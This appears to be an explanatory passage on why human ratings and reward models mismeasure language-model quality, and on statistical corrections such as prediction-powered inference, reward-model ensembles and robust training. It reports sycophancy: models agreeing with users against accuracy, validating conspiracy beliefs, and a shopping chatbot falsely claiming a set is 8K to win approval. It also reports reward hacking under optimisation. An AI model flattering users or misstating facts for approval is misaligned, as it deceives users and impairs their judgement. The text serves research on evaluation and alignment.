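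More recent work has studied agreement with the user, which is as easy to notice as confidence. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one language model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions. An objective version had to put accuracy above agreement, one version had to agree with the user even at the expense of accuracy, and a baseline had no special instructions. All the versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, final accuracy was 81.9% for the objective version, 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the most agreeable version. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.41 for the baseline, and people also found the objective version less respectful.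 Ratings for the baseline and the most agreeable version did not differ significantly.

The accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks, so the study does not show that people preferred wrong answers. Participants could not notice the difference in accuracy, because the policy questions have no agreed answers. The objective version may also have sounded colder. The result is still a problem for anyone who uses satisfaction ratings to measure quality, because the much more reliable assistant received similar or lower ratings.

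### Quick approval and later judgement

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within three days because it flattered users. The update also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but says it can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment is that the changes in the update together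 weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Those changes also included fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past conversations, so the buttons were probably one cause among several.

Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That test measured thumbs-up rates, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use, so it shared the weakness of the new reward signal. None of the evaluations measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

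A model fitted to such data would miss the same things, however accurate its predictions were. If developers code a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, a squared-error fit estimates the share of thumbs-up ratings a response would receive from the people who click. Those people usually click before acting on the answer.

Experiments confirm that flattery pleases people in the short run. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers, both in imagined situations and in live conversations. They also trusted the sycophantic system's ability and integrity more, although its answers could impair their judgement.

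Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied the same tension in real use of Anthropic's assistant Claude. They had a language model review more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down and flag those that risked distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some flagged conversations, for example, Claude had confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy or written romantic messages for the user to send word for word. Flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average for all three kinds of risk.

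The pattern partly reversed when the conversation showed that the harm had occurred. For value judgements and actions, the share of thumbs-up fell well below average, and users often expressed regret in these conversations. For beliefs, the share stayed above average, presumably because people who have adopted a false belief do not know that it is false. Users rated whole conversations, so nobody can tell how they would have rated a more careful answer. The severe cases are also rare, and even the most common kind occurs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

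Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give a reason why early approval can go wrong. The value of advice depends on what happens when someone follows it, but a person who rates the advice at once has to guess what will happen, and the advice itself influences the guess. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a purchase is worth 1 if the set has it, −1 if it does not, and 0 if the shopper buys nothing. The shop has no such set. If a chatbot falsely claims that one set is 8K and the shopper is 90% sure that this is true, the purchase seems to be worth

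0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

The false claim has a real value of −1. An honest chatbot would tell the shopper that no set qualifies, which has a value of 0. Immediate ratings may favour the false claim even though the honest answer is better by one point.

Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, one on immediate judgements of the conversation and the other on judgements made after a simulation had revealed some of the consequences of the purchase. A language model played the customer and supplied the feedback for both. The team then recruited 200 people to shop with one chatbot or the other and rate the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought a product then found out whether it met their requirements. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

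| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same first ratings, so a perfect model of those ratings would score them almost equally. The value of people's decisions differed by 0.59, and the second ratings reflected the difference. Outcomes are unusually easy to reveal in a made-up shop with a fixed list of requirements, whereas it may take years to learn whether advice about a career or a marriage was right.

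### Whose ratings the model predicts

The best-known comparison of expert and crowd judgement comes from translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues asked professional translators, who could see whole documents, to mark errors in the output of the top systems from the 2020 WMT competition for English to German and Chinese to English. The professionals ranked the systems substantially differently from WMT's crowd workers, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine output. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowd workers did. A regression model that predicted the crowd's ratings perfectly would have reproduced the crowd's ranking. Expertise may not account for the whole difference, because the professionals marked individual errors while the crowd workers gave overall scores.

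Choosing better raters does not solve the problem when people want different things. Suppose 60% of a product's users want brief answers and rate a brief answer 4 and a long one 1, while the other 40% give the opposite ratings. The raters represent the users perfectly, and the model predicts the average ratings exactly.

| | 60% of users | 40% of users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 4 | 1 | 2.8 |
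| Long answer | 1 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Medium answer | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

A policy optimised for this score gives everyone the medium answer, which is nobody's favourite. If the system could identify each user's type, it could get a rating of 4 every time. The model's error does not include the lost point, because the model predicts only the average rating.

People split in this way over flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that theirs gave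 the most objective advice. If a developer builds a single assistant to suit the largest group, nearly half of the participants get a style they did not choose.

An average also depends on how people use the scale. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and give them 3 and 2, while 40% prefer B and give A a 0 and B a 4. The averages are 1.8 for A and 2.8 for B, so B wins although most raters prefer A. That may be fair if the minority feels much more strongly, and unfair if it just uses the ends of the scale more freely. Standardising each person's ratings, as Kreutzer and colleagues did, gives everyone the same spread, and A wins. Either method involves a judgement about how much each person's preferences should count, which can't be made from the ratings alone.

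In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem as compression. A single score has to represent values that differ between people and situations, so very different responses can receive the same score. Optimisation then moves towards whichever of those responses is easiest to produce.

### Standards that move

A fitted model keeps the standards of the people who rated its training data, but people's standards can change. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked which ones were blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical proposals became rare, they began to reject harmless ones. The effect persisted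 even when the researchers warned participants about it or paid them to resist it.

The same effect may well occur when people rate AI answers, although these experiments did not test it. As a policy improves, bad answers become rare, and raters may start to give lower ratings to answers they used to consider adequate. Knox and Stone suspected that the people who trained their agents did something similar.

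If standards tighten by half a point for every response, a model fitted to the old ratings still ranks responses correctly but overestimates every new rating by that amount. Retraining on old and new ratings together can be worse. Suppose raters gave the old policy's answers an average of 2.9 in January. The new policy's answers would deserve 3.4 by the same standards, but by June the raters have become half a point stricter and give them 2.9. A model fitted to both sets would learn to give the improvements no credit. Developers can detect the shift in standards by mixing some of January's answers into the June batch.

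Stricter ratings are not necessarily worse. If users have also come to expect more, the June ratings are a better guide to what they want, and the January model is out of date. If only the raters have changed, because they see so few bad answers, the January ratings are closer to what users want.

The uses of a system and the people who rate it also change. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI noted that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier. Warm agreement may be harmless in an answer about holiday plans but dangerous in an answer to someone in a crisis, so a score learned mainly from casual conversations may be a poor guide to conversations with people in crisis.

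Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in subject matter does not fully explain it. They could not separate the other possible causes. Users may have become more willing to reveal their troubles, or more vulnerable users may have begun to give feedback. Better models may also have drawn fewer complaints about simple failures, leaving other kinds of conversation as a larger share of the sample. These are changes in what people rate and who rates it, and they do not show that any individual's standard changed. Even so, by the end of 2025 a model fitted to the 2024 ratings would have been predicting ratings from a different mix of people and conversations.

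### What better ratings can fix

Defenders of ratings can point out that careful human judgement exposed most of these failures. Professional translators corrected the crowd's ranking, and Liang's shoppers corrected their own ratings. On this view, ratings remain the best evidence of what people value, and researchers should collect better ratings from experts who have clearer criteria and more time.

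There is good evidence that expertise improves ratings. Besides the translation study, more qualified annotators found about five times as many errors as WMT's annotators did with nearly the same protocol. But experts are few and their ratings are expensive, so developers have to give those ratings extra weight to keep the larger supply of ordinary feedback from outweighing them. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about GPT-4o, but the company gave more weight to ordinary users' approval. It has since committed to blocking releases over such doubts, even when user tests look good.

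Clearer criteria helped less in the study by Hosking and colleagues. The people marking errors had a definition for each kind of error and were told to judge facts independently of the request. As a check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different request. The markers correctly called it irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, perhaps because its irrelevance gave them a bad impression of the whole answer. Hosking and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that trained and well-motivated raters would do better. Payment for accuracy was not enough in the study by Wen and colleagues. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, but they still approved most of the wrong answers after training.

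Criteria may matter more when developers decide what to reward. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited risky answers and used the model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. Risky answers became neither much more nor much less common, so the model did not reproduce users' apparent preference for them, but it did not counteract it either.

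More time clearly helps when the evidence is in front of the rater. The correct answers in Wen's question task came from three to five people who read without a time limit, while the evaluators had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens and take roughly a quarter of an hour to read. The programming results do not settle whether more time helps, because the students spent only 18 seconds longer on each program after training (558 seconds, up from 540). They still made more mistakes.

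More time does not help raters who lack the evidence they need. Liang's shoppers could not have discovered that the television was not 8K by studying the chatbot's false claim for longer. Their ratings became much more informative once they had seen the product. Extra time or expertise also would not make people who want brief answers agree with people who want long ones. The same may be true of disagreements about the objective assistant that Naveed and Fain tested. If users disliked its manner, they were the best judges of that, and an expert who valued its accuracy would have been judging a different quality.

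## Using fresh human ratings to correct the model

Developers can use fresh ratings of a system's current outputs to correct their estimate of its average quality, which often takes only a few hundred ratings. They can also use the ratings to improve the score each output receives in training, but this is harder because optimisation favours outputs whose scores are still too high. Either way, any bias the raters share carries over into the result.

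### Narrow intervals in the wrong place

Arena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. Arena also trained a reward model to predict the votes. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, took 280,737 comparisons that had both a human vote and a predicted one. For each of 73 models, they calculated a win rate and a 90% confidence interval from the predicted votes, treating them as if people had cast them. The intervals should have contained the human win rate for about 90% of the models, but they contained it for 19%.

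The intervals were narrow because the median model had 7,918 comparisons, which gives an interval of at most about 0.9 percentage points on either side. If the reward model overrates a system by 2 points, the interval misses the true score, and more predicted votes only make it narrower around the same wrong value. The same problem occurred when Gao and colleagues compared translation systems using GEMBA, a metric that prompts a language model for a judgement. The uncorrected 95% intervals covered the true difference only about 30% of the time.

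### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a remedy called prediction-powered inference. The developers score every response with the model and have people rate a random sample. They subtract the model's average score on the sample from the average human rating, then add the result to the model's average score across all responses.

Suppose a system has produced 10,200 responses and people rate 200 of them. The model's scores average 3.40 on the 10,000 unrated responses and 3.30 on the rated ones, while the human ratings average 2.90. The model's scores average 0.40 too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 3.40 − 0.40 = 3.00. The same estimate comes from adding 0.10 to the human average of 2.90, because the sample appears, from the model's scores, to be 0.10 worse than the other responses.

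The general form has a weight, λ, for how far to trust that adjustment:

estimate = average rating + λ × (average score of unrated responses − average score of rated responses)

With λ = 0, the estimate is the average human rating, 2.90. With λ = 0.6 it is 2.96, and with λ = 1 it is 3.00.

The estimate is unbiased even if the model's scores are biased. The rated responses are a random sample, so their average rating is unbiased, and their average model score has the same expected value as that of the unrated responses. The bracket therefore averages zero over repeated samples, whatever the scores are. If the model scored every response 1 point too high, both averages in the bracket would rise by 1 and the estimate would not change. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, point out that this holds exactly only if λ does not depend on the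 ratings. In practice developers estimate λ from the same ratings, which makes little difference in large samples.

The choice of significance test can matter a good deal in small samples. Gao and colleagues simulated comparisons between two equally good systems with 20 rated passages. A test that should wrongly report a difference 5% of the time did so 7% to 12% of the time. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the sign of each passage's difference and recalculates the result many times, did so about 5% of the time.

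### The best weight and the saving

When there are many unrated responses, the uncertainty in the estimate comes almost entirely from the rated ones. It depends on the variance of R − λĥ, the part of a rating that the weighted score does not account for:

Var(R − λĥ) = σ_R² + λ²σ_h² − 2λρσ_Rσ_h

Here σ_R and σ_h are the standard deviations of the ratings and the scores, and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance is smallest at λ = ρσ_R/σ_h, where it equals (1 − ρ²)σ_R². The number of ratings needed for a given precision therefore falls by about ρ², which is 36% for a correlation of 0.6 and 9% for a correlation of 0.3.

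In the example, if the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.27 and the correlation is 0.6, a 95% interval from the 200 ratings alone extends 0.18 points either way. The correction narrows this to 0.14 points, which would take about 310 ratings without it. The exact share of ratings saved is ρ² × U/(L + U) for L rated and U unrated responses, so the correction saves less when there are few unrated responses relative to rated ones. With equal numbers of each, a correlation of 0.6 saves only 18%.

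A poor choice of the weight λ can raise the variance. If the scores vary as much as the ratings and the correlation is 0.3, setting λ to 1 raises the variance by 40%, while the best weight, 0.3, lowers it by 9%. Regression models have an advantage here because, if a model is calibrated on the system's responses, the covariance between ratings and scores equals the variance of the scores, so the best weight is about 1. The variance then falls by the share of the variance in ratings that the model explains.

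Rater noise also limits the saving. It caps the correlation between the model's predictions and single ratings, so the share of ratings saved cannot exceed the reliability of a single rating. If that reliability is 0.45, even a model that predicted every response's conditional mean exactly would save at most 45% of the ratings.

An older method, devised by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 for medical screening tests, uses a yes-or-no judge's error rates to correct its results. Suppose a judge approves 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If it approves 62% of a system's answers, the share of good ones must be (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.60. Developers have to estimate both rates from rated answers, and dividing by 0.70 magnifies any error. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples. They also show that the most efficient way to use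 a judge is to calibrate it, by replacing each judgement with the average human label of the answers that received it. For yes-or-no labels, the best λ already achieves this efficiency.

### Savings measured on translations

Developers usually want to know which of two systems is better. Gao and colleagues therefore apply the correction to the difference between two systems' scores. People rate both systems' translations of the same passages, and the metric scores both systems on all passages. The saving is the squared correlation between the human and metric score differences, averaged over all pairs of systems. The table shows the best metric on each of six WMT data sets, with BLEU for comparison.

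| Data set | Best metric | Ratings saved | Ratings saved with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | COMET | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

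The best metrics are all models fitted to human ratings, and they save 9% to 19% of the ratings. Gao and colleagues also simulated how many ratings each test would need to detect a real difference 80% of the time. Across metrics, the simulated saving in ratings correlated with the calculated saving at 0.86 to 0.99.

The savings are modest because metrics predict differences between systems less well than they predict single scores. On the Czech–Ukrainian data, the average correlation was 0.43 for single scores and 0.25 for differences. A long, difficult sentence probably lowers every system's rating and every metric's score. This shared effect raises the correlation for single scores but cancels out when one system's score is subtracted from another's.

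A metric can rank systems very well and still save few human ratings. On the Japanese–English data, the metric XLsim had the highest correlation with the systems' average human scores, 0.987, but saved only 5.6% of the ratings. The saving depends on the metric's errors on individual passages, which are hidden when scores are averaged over more than a thousand passages. A metric's saving also varies between data sets. CometKiwi saved 18.6% on English to Chinese but 2.5% on Czech to Ukrainian.

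The choice of passages often mattered more than the metric. On each of the three 2022 data sets, a human-only comparison would have had more than twice the variance if people had rated different passages for the two systems instead of the same ones. Using the same passages requires no extra ratings.

### Using scores to choose what people rate

Scores can also help before anyone has rated anything. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared this use of scores with correction. They took data that people had fully labelled, gave each procedure the labels for only a quarter of the items, and measured how close its estimate came to the full human average. Three of the data sets contained comparisons between chatbot answers. The fourth contained answers from 19 question-answering systems to the same 1,000 questions, with human labels for whether the cited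 evidence supported each answer.

The reference procedure sorts the items into ten bins by score and has people label the same share of every bin. It then averages the human labels, weighting each bin by its size. The scores are used only to form the bins, which keep the sample from containing too many good or bad items by chance. On the comparison data, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimate by 7% to 38% compared with sampling without the bins.

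After binning, a correction reduced the remaining error by only 1.00% to 5.27%, even with the best possible weight for each bin, calculated from the complete human labels. Scores within a bin are similar, so they hardly distinguish one item from another. Without bins, a fitted correction reduced the error by 5% to 38%, almost the same range as binning. The two methods mostly use the same information, and binning needs no fitted weight.

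A more ambitious plan is to collect more labels where people's judgements vary most, using the model's confidence to guess where that is. This halved the error for one question-answering system but raised it by 72% for another. The second system's top bin had scores close to 1, which implied that nearly every answer was well supported, so the plan cut the bin's labels from 25 to 5. People accepted only 77% of the answers in that bin, so the model's overconfidence had led to fewer labels for outputs that it overrated.

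Liu and colleagues also tried using a fifth of the labelling budget for a pilot to learn where judgements vary. Averaging the pilot's and the model's recommendations for how many labels each bin should receive gave a lower error than using the model's alone for 17 of the 19 systems. But the 95% intervals covered the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, partly because the pilot labels affect how many more labels their bin receives, which changes their own weight in the average. On the comparison data, the blend helped in one of eight cases.

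More accurate averages did not always lead to better decisions. Allocating labels by the model's confidence reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems. But with 100 labels per system, this method picked the wrong system as the best in 14.2% of trials, compared with 10.1% for equal shares. With 350 labels, both figures were below 1%. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with score bins, equal shares and a plain human average, and using a more complex method only if it improves the decision at hand.

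### Borrowing the errors of earlier systems

A newly released model has no human votes yet, so Tan and Zrnic use the reward model's mistakes on earlier models. For each earlier model, they subtract the win rate in the predicted votes from the win rate in the human votes. They take a range that contains most of these gaps and add it to the interval from the new model's predicted votes. If the predicted votes give 52% to 54% and the gaps mostly lie between −3 and +1 points, the new interval runs from 49% to 55%.

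On the Arena data, these intervals covered all 73 win rates. Their median width was 6.7 percentage points, which is wide for a leaderboard where the leading models may differ by less. A version that estimates the win rate only among the votes that would eventually be collected, rather than among all possible votes, had a median width of 3.2 points and covered 91.8% of the win rates.

The method assumes that the new model's gap is like a random draw from the same population as the earlier gaps, a condition that Tan and Zrnic call task exchangeability. Their proof allows for departures from this condition, but the guaranteed coverage falls as the new case becomes less like the old ones. A system trained against the same reward model clearly departs from it, because training raised the scores that the reward model gives the system, so its gap is probably larger than that of models trained in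 other ways. Developers who have optimised a system against a score therefore need human ratings of that system.

### Why a corrected average does not protect training

Prediction-powered inference corrects the estimated average rating but not the individual scores. Applying a correction of −0.40 to every score would not change which response scores highest, so best-of-n selection would still pick the same one.

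In Gans's example of three responses, the proxy score averages 0.552 under the original policy and true quality averages 0.743. Adding 0.191 to every score corrects the average exactly but doesn't change the ranking, so the poor response still scores highest, at 0.83 against 0.81 for the good one. When developers select the highest-scoring of 64 draws, the corrected scores average 0.83, while true quality is 0.54. The correction makes this estimate worse because the developers measured the correction on the original policy.

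Developers can detect the problem by collecting human ratings for a new random sample of the optimised policy's outputs at regular points in training, and they can stop when the corrected average begins to fall. The method will usually save fewer ratings as training continues, because the policy concentrates on high-scoring responses, and their scores vary less and tend to follow the human ratings less closely. If every output had the same score, the model would save no ratings and the corrected average would equal the plain average of the human ratings.

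Even small samples can reveal gross failures. The hotel review made up 23% of the output in the BLEURT experiment by Yan and colleagues, so a person reading 20 randomly chosen translations would have had a more than 99% chance of seeing it.

### Rating the new outputs and refitting

To improve the scores themselves, developers can have people rate the new policy's outputs, add these ratings to the training data, refit the model and resume optimisation. The new sample contains far more of the responses that matter for correcting the model. In Gans's example, best-of-16 selection makes the poor response 14 times as common.

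Refitting also limits the error on the new policy's outputs. Suppose half of the rated responses now come from the old policy and half from the new one. No response is more than twice as probable under the new policy as in this mixture, so

average squared error under the new policy ≤ 2 × average squared error on the mixture

The refitted model's RMSE on the new policy's outputs is therefore at most √2 times its RMSE on the mixture. If its RMSE is 0.5 on held-out responses from the mixture, it is at most 0.71 on the new policy's outputs, however much the policy has changed.

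This limit applies only to the policy whose outputs people rated. Further training changes the policy, and the error can grow again. Refitting the model more often means the policy changes less between refits. For example, if developers select the best of four responses, and then the best of four such winners using the same model, they have in effect selected the best of 16, and the average error can reach √16 = 4 times the RMSE. If they collect human ratings of the first winners and refit the model before the second selection, the average error for that selection can reach at most √4 = 2 times the new RMSE.

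In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic updated their preference models and policies roughly once a week with fresh human feedback, using comparisons instead of ratings. To check that any gain did not come just from having more data, they trained two policies on equal numbers of comparisons. One used only comparisons of early models' responses, and the other used a mixture that included responses from later, already trained models. Crowd workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

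The method's main drawback is the rating time it requires in every round. Collecting three ratings for each of 1,000 responses takes about 28 hours at the 34 seconds that WMT's annotators spent on a segment, and about 315 hours at the 6.31 minutes of the most careful group. Each round may also be less informative than the one before, because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied. Bai and colleagues partly dealt with this by collecting feedback on several versions of the policy at once.

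Developers should not use the same ratings to refit the model and to correct its average. A model fits the responses it was trained on better than others, so a correction based on its errors on those responses will be too small. If the model had memorised the ratings, the correction would be zero and the estimate would be the model's uncorrected average. Developers can hold back some of the ratings for the correction, or they can fit one model to each half of the ratings, correct each model using its errors on the other half, and average the two estimates.

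### Combining several models

A developer can fit several models to the same ratings without collecting more ratings. Models that start from different random settings can agree on ordinary responses but disagree on unusual ones, where the ratings do not determine the score. To be cautious, the developer can use the lowest of the models' scores, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement.

Suppose five models score response A 2.0, 3.9, 2.4, 3.6 and 2.1, and response B 2.9, 3.1, 3.0, 2.9 and 3.1. A developer who had only the second model would choose A, 3.9 to 3.1. A developer who had all five and compared each response's lowest score would choose B, 2.9 to 2.0.

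Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested such combinations, or ensembles, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. As in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a large reward model replaced the human raters. In best-of-n selection, the ensembles' cautious scores practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, they always reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance. The results held when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

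An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members share. If a share c of each model's error variance is common to all k models, the average of their scores has an error variance of

c + (1 − c)/k

times that of one model. With c = 0.5, five models reduce the error variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50%. Taking the lowest score does not help either when every model overrates the same response. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found this limit in practice in *Helping or Herding?* Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members had been pretrained separately and not just fitted from different random settings. Some kinds of reward hacking survived even so, because all the models made similar mistakes.

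Combining different kinds of metrics should therefore help more than combining copies of the same one. For example, averaging BLEURT with a different metric stopped the collapse into hotel reviews.

Scoring with five models also takes five times as much computing. For Google's translation data, that would mean up to 16.5 million scores per language pair instead of 3.3 million. Too much caution can also worsen results. In experiments by Wang, Liu and Blanchet, guarding against the lowest possible reward gave worse results than ordinary reinforcement learning.

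### Training against the worst proxy

An ensemble covers only the errors on which its members happen to disagree. The robust method that Liu, Sun and Zheng published in April 2026 covers every error that is consistent with a given correlation between the proxy and the true reward. With both rewards rescaled as in the proof by Laidlaw and colleagues, any true reward Z with correlation r to the proxy Z' has the form

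Z = rZ' + √(1 − r²) · W

W is the unknown part of the true reward that the proxy does not predict. The goal of training is to find the policy that does best when each policy is evaluated under the W that is worst for it.

Gans's example has only three responses, so W can take only one form or its exact opposite. W is 6.9 or −6.9 for the poor response, −0.3 or 0.3 for the good one, and almost zero for the middling one. A policy that always gives the poor response could therefore be very good or terrible. The policy with the best worst case gives the good response 95.5% of the time and the poor one 4.5%, because the effects of W then cancel out. It raises average quality from 0.743 to 0.878, slightly less than the 0.9 from always giving the good response. It also gives the poor response more than twice as often as the original policy does, because some rewards with the same correlation to the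 proxy would make that response the best of the three.

The same policy is best for any assumed correlation up to 0.999. With the χ² penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues, the policy depends more on the assumed correlation. The poor response gets a share of 5% if the developer assumes the actual correlation of 0.88, 7% for 0.98 and 29% for 0.999. The 29% share lowers average quality to about 0.755. This fits the steadier results that Liu, Sun and Zheng reported for their method.

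The calculation is harder because the worst W changes with the policy, and it can't be solved exactly for long texts, which have far too many alternatives. The guaranteed gain also shrinks as the proxy gets worse. In the example, the gain is 0.98r standard deviations, where r is the correlation, so it is 0.86 for r = 0.88 and 0.29 for r = 0.3. Developers can estimate r from fresh ratings of the original policy's outputs if they correct the estimate for rater noise.
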